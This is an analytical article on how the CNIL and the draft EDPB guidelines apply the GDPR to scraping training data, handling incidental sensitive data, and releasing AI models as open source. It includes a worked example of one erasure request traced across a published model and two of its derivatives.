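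The CNIL did not change its interpretation. It replied that the deciding factor is how the developer configures the tool, and that some critics had misunderstood the deletion duty, since a developer may keep sensitive data that it needs if an Article 9 exception applies. This reply does not address the argument about informing the public, and it only partly answers the practical objection. If duties depend on capabilities, a developer that is bad at detecting sensitive data has to do less than one that is good at it, and a developer that never looks will seldom learn what it holds. The CNIL reduces this problem in its checklist by asking for immediate deletion, automated where possible, which requires the developer to look for sensitive data.

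Some contributors argued that data are sensitive only if the developer uses them to infer something about a person, as the CNIL and the EDPB accept for some camera images. The CNIL rejected this argument, citing the Court's judgment in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), under which the ban applies whether or not the controller is seeking sensitive information. A developer's intentions therefore cannot change which data are sensitive, though the CNIL reads *GC and Others* to mean that they affect how much the developer has to do about such data.

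### The European draft

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply to private organisations that scrape other people's sites, or have someone else scrape them, to train generative AI. The CNIL took part in the drafting, and the guidelines repeat its text generator example and much of its list. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, so the final wording may differ.

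| Measure | CNIL | EDPB draft |
|---|---|---|
| Precise criteria, filters, exclusion of sites that cannot be filtered | Mandatory | Expected under data minimisation |
| Respect for robots.txt and CAPTCHAs | Mandatory | Expected under data minimisation; also covers ai.txt |
| Exclusion of intrusive sites and login-only pages | Additional safeguard | Additional safeguard |
| Pseudonymisation | Additional safeguard | Expected where feasible; also an additional safeguard |
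| Naming the scraped sites | Categories are enough if sources are very numerous | As complete a list as possible, with reasons for omissions |
| Incidental sensitive data | Prevent collection; delete once identified | Four conditions, with duties that continue after training |

The CNIL treats scraping a site in defiance of its robots.txt file as outside what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB uses softer language, writing that people who know about the restriction are "less likely" to expect scraping. The two positions are closer than this wording suggests, because the EDPB separately tells developers to exclude sites that object. It also gives the example of a platform that uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data. The EDPB concludes that those users cannot reasonably expect scraping for that purpose. The softer wording could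 matter for a site whose users have never heard of its robots.txt file, but the developer would still have to explain why it ignored the file.

If a platform is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, those users can reasonably expect third parties to use their data for AI. However, the EDPB says that the absence of a robots.txt file never amounts to consent.

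In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, the scraping company Zyte, whose business depends on access to websites, welcomes the draft's narrow scope but criticises the "real legal weight" that robots.txt, ai.txt and CAPTCHAs would have in deciding whether collection is lawful. Under the CNIL's reading of the GDPR, developers in France have had to respect robots.txt since June 2025, so Zyte's objection is stronger for ai.txt, which is still new.

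Listing sources could take developers more work under the EDPB's expectations than under the CNIL's checklist. The checklist lets a developer with millions of sources describe them by category, while the EDPB expects the developer to name as many as it can, say which types are missing and explain why. The EDPB also suggests, as good practice, publishing the domain names and addresses in a searchable format with the collection dates. People could then check whether a developer had scraped a site they use, which they can't do with a list of categories.

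The two authorities differ most on sensitive data. The EDPB accepts that *GC and Others* can be relevant to scraping, but it warns against treating the judgment as a general exemption and sets four conditions. The processing must have relevant similarities with that of a search engine. The developer must collect sensitive data only incidentally, must find it difficult or impossible to assess whether such data are present, and must take measures to prevent them from being disseminated. These measures go well beyond filtering and deletion. The developer must test the model, make it resistant to attempts to extract data and filter its outputs, and whoever uses the model in an AI system must keep monitoring what it produces.

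The similarity requirement revives the objection that the CNIL left unanswered. Search engines and training crawlers both visit pages indiscriminately, without being able to check each one first. But a search engine sends readers to a page that its publisher can still correct or remove, while the EDPB observes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The EDPB does not say which similarities count. If national authorities read the condition strictly, a developer could take every measure on the CNIL's list and still be unable to rely on the judgment. It would then need an Article 9 exception for each piece of sensitive data in its crawl. The exception proposed in the Digital Omnibus would give developers another option.

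## Releasing a model as open source

Many of the safeguards in the CNIL's guidance depend on the developer keeping control of its model, so that it can filter outputs, retrain the model and move users to a new version. A developer that publishes its model gives up much of this control, because anyone can keep and alter a copy. The CNIL drafted a separate sheet on open-source release in 2024 but did not finalise it with the others in June 2025.

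### What the draft counts as open source

AI developers have no agreed definition of an open-source model. In the draft, *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024), the CNIL therefore sorted what developers publish into three groups:

- transparency about development: the training code, the training data, and documentation of how the developer collected the data and trained the model;
- transparency about the model: its weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) and a description of its design, performance and limitations;
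- access to the model: a software library, code for running it, an API (an interface through which other programs can query it), or a licence to use, change and redistribute it.

To release a model as open source, a developer must at least publish its weights. Someone who has the weights can run, test and modify the model on their own computer, whereas an API only lets them send queries on the developer's terms. The CNIL's companion analysis, *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, excluded models available only through an API or a user interface, such as GPT-3.5.

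Outsiders can test a model for bias in particular situations using only its weights, but they need the training data to check whether the dataset was representative. To find bias in how the developer collected or labelled the data, they also need to know how it built the dataset.

However, a published dataset can expose the personal data in it to everyone, so the CNIL did not recommend publication in every case. It suggested publishing synthetic data, statistics about the dataset, or a representative sample that the developer has checked for personal data. These substitutes make it harder for people to find out whether the dataset contains their data. For example, people can use the website Have I Been Trained? to look for their pictures in the LAION image datasets, which they could not do if the developer had released only statistics.

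### Benefits, risks and safeguards

According to Kristensen and colleagues, the draft lists greater transparency and peer review among the benefits of openness, and malicious use and security problems among the risks. The companion analysis adds that charities and schools can adapt a model they could not afford to build, and that researchers can check whether it has memorised personal data. The developer also benefits, because volunteers improve its product and other companies may come to depend on it. The CNIL cited a US Federal Trade Commission warning that firms may open a model to attract users and close it later. A developer that does this has a weaker claim to be acting in society's interest, which matters in the balancing test.

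Misuse is hard to prevent because users can remove a published model's filters. They can also disable its protections by accident when they fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Others may build on the model before outside reviewers find its flaws. The CNIL pointed out that a Stanford team released Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, two weeks after the original, and that another derivative, Vicuna, followed a week later.

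A derivative model can also be used for a purpose that the people whose data trained the original could not have foreseen. The final legitimate interest sheet gives the example of an open-source image classifier that someone later uses to sort people by sexual orientation. The CNIL considers this use outside data subjects' reasonable expectations.

Kristensen and colleagues summarise the draft's safeguards as sufficient transparency, restrictive licences, technical security and measures to inform people and help them exercise their rights. In the analysis, the CNIL suggested testing a generative model with prompts such as "Mr X lives in ...", where the training data contain the answer, and paying outsiders to look for weaknesses. It also considered asking everyone who downloads a model for their contact details. It admitted that this goes against the spirit of open source, although people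 who downloaded Meta's Llama from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face often had to give theirs already. The CNIL labelled all these proposals work in progress.

### Objections and postponement

The CNIL published little about the responses to this draft. Its summary of contributions, *Fiches pratiques IA sur la mobilisation de l’intérêt légitime* (2025), covers only the two sheets it finalised in June 2025.

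Criteo wanted a definition of open source based on the weights, documentation and an analysis of the model. It argued that publishing the training code or data should remain optional so that developers can stay competitive. It said reviewers find bias mainly by observing a model's outputs, but also that someone should audit the data before training. If the data stay secret, only the developer can do that audit. Criteo also opposed extra duties for those who release open models, because these could harm smaller competitors and research. That concern about cost is reasonable, but a small developer's model can leak personal data just as a large one's can.

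CIPL answered "N/A" on the open-source sheet. Elsewhere in its reply, it noted that the developer of an open-source model often has no control over how others deploy it and no access to the data they process with it.

In June 2025 the CNIL removed the open-source measure from the draft list of safeguards. It promised a new "use case" sheet that would explain in more detail when an open release complies with the GDPR. In the meantime, it added a safeguard to the legitimate interest sheet: licences that forbid using a model to re-identify individuals.

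In the English text of January 2026, the CNIL still counts an open-source release as a benefit in the balancing test, "provided sufficient safeguards are in place", and still lists publishing weights and source code among good transparency practices. For the safeguards, it refers to a "dedicated article in French" without giving a title or date. This reference does not show that the CNIL has completed the promised sheet. The draft and the proposals in the companion analysis are provisional, so a developer cannot treat either as the CNIL's settled list of safeguards.

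### When the GDPR applies to the model itself

A developer that publishes a model may be publishing personal data. Unless the model passes the anonymity test set out in the EDPB's opinion (2024), the GDPR can apply to storing, sharing and using it, as well as to the original training.

The CNIL's sheet on the status of models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can assess and document whether the GDPR applies to their model. The CNIL says that a developer can avoid processing personal data by, for example, building robust filters into the system around the model. These filters can work when a company runs the model on its own servers, but they offer little protection once it has published the weights, because users can run the model without them. The same model could therefore fall outside the GDPR behind a well-protected API but within it after an open release. A developer that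 wants to publish its model has to rely more on what it does before and during training, such as removing duplicates and names.

*Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025) summarises 27 responses to the CNIL's questionnaire on how the GDPR applies to AI models. Several respondents agreed that the GDPR should apply whenever someone can extract personal data from a model. Others argued that it never applies to models, some relying on a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority. One respondent warned that without clear thresholds, the GDPR would cover many models that pose little real risk, which would particularly affect open source. The EDPB's opinion leaves little room for a blanket exclusion, but the complaint about thresholds still has merit because the EDPB set no figure for the "insignificant" likelihood of extraction it allows in an anonymous model. Many respondents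 also thought that existing tests could not reliably show that a model was anonymous.

Criteo accepted that open models seem easier to attack, but argued that they are also easier to audit and so potentially more secure. However, an audit can improve only the next version, not copies people have already downloaded.

### An erasure request across three models

Suppose a published language model gives out a woman's home address, which it memorised from a scraped web page. A company has fine-tuned the model on customer emails and published the result. A hobbyist has compressed the company's version to run on a laptop. The woman asks the original developer to erase her address.

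The developer first has to establish what the model has memorised. In the English text of its rights sheet, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the CNIL acknowledges that developers usually cannot find a particular person in a model's weights. It recommends that they tell people what further information would help, such as a username, and query the model with carefully chosen prompts. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* confirms that the final recommendations extend people's rights to models that are not anonymous.

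Once the developer has confirmed the problem, it should delete the address from its training data and consider retraining the model. The CNIL expects retraining unless it would be disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could cause. A developer can handle several requests in one round of retraining. It normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months if the work is complex.

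None of the questionnaire's respondents thought that developers should have to retrain in every case, and some considered retraining always disproportionate. CIPL preferred output filters, which block answers about a person without changing the model. But filters would not help the woman much because, as CIPL itself noted, developers lose control of a model after an open release. The developer can filter its own chatbot, but not the company's or the hobbyist's.

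If the developer retrains the model, it has to reach everyone who holds the old version. Article 19 GDPR requires a controller to tell each recipient of personal data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends using an API for these notices or at least keeping download logs. A developer without either can publicly announce the new version and urge people to delete the old one, but it will not know who has done so.

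The company is in the developer's log and receives the notice. It also accepted a licence that, as the CNIL recommends, requires users to apply objections, corrections and erasures to any system they build from the model. Criteo compared such a model update to a security patch but conceded that it becomes complicated after fine-tuning. The company's own training is part of the old weights, so the company has to fine-tune the developer's new version from the beginning.

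Some respondents proposed making whoever fine-tunes a model responsible for answering requests about it. But the summary also records the view that retraining is not feasible for users who have fine-tuned a model or lost contact with its provider. The company in this example has never had the original training data, so it could not remove the address itself if the developer refused to retrain. If the company were solely responsible, the woman would have a right only against the company, which could do little more than filter its own service.

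The hobbyist downloaded the model from the company, so they do not appear in the developer's log. The notice will reach them only if the company kept its own log and passed on the licence terms. Even then, the GDPR may not apply to the hobbyist, because it does not cover purely personal activities. The CNIL left open how far this exemption extends to volunteers in open-source projects.

A licence against re-identification would forbid both of them from using the model to identify people, but it would not remove the address. The CNIL recognises that restrictive licences do not stop malicious users. The woman may therefore have her address removed from the current versions while older copies that contain it continue to circulate.

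One respondent suggested prohibiting open release by default when a model has memorised personal data. This would prevent the problem more reliably than notices and licences, but it could rule out many useful models, since researchers can often extract some information about the training data. Another preferred to make the provider responsible for maintaining a channel for users to pass on requests and receive the response. This would allow open release but would still miss people who downloaded the model anonymously.

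### Tracing a model's descendants

The CNIL's tool Genmod could help the woman find the company's and the hobbyist's versions if they are on Hugging Face. A user enters a model's name and sees the models it came from and those derived from it. The CNIL released Genmod in November 2025 and published an improved version on 26 August 2026. The new version is available in English, and the CNIL can now update its data every week. An unlimited search takes about twenty seconds, and the detailed results list the most downloaded models first.

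In the tool's French notice, *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, the CNIL distinguishes four ways of making a derivative model. People can fine-tune a model, store its weights less precisely to save memory, add a small adapter that needs little computing power, or merge it with another model. Hugging Face hosted two million models in September 2025, so nobody could trace by hand which models derive from which.

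Someone who knows that one model has memorised their data can use Genmod to find others that may have inherited it, and contact their publishers. The tool does not search for a person's name or test what a model contains. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) describes a derivative only as "likely" to contain personal data from the original. Respondents to the CNIL's questionnaire said that fine-tuning or reducing the precision of the weights can weaken what a model has memorised. A derivative may therefore no longer produce the data, and the person would have to test it to find out.

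Genmod also relies on Hugging Face's public data, so it cannot show a copy on a company's private servers or a model published only elsewhere. It does not send requests or make anyone comply with them. It would help the woman most alongside the licence terms, because the licence could oblige the company to act once Genmod had identified it.

### Guidance still to come

When the CNIL completed the second series in July 2025, it announced recommendations for everyone involved in AI, from those who design models to those who reuse them or build them into products. It planned to publish them in the second half of 2025 and hold a public consultation. The recommendations would cover open source and how the GDPR affects models that are not anonymous. The CNIL also began work with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners on PANAME, a software library for testing whether a model processes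 personal data.

At least part of this work was unfinished when the CNIL set out its plans for 2026. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists the application of the GDPR to non-anonymous models among the subjects the CNIL still intended to clarify. The report mentions planned consultations on several security topics but none on the AI value chain, and it does not say whether the consultation promised for 2025 took place. The CNIL described the programme as indicative, so listing a subject did not guarantee publication that year.
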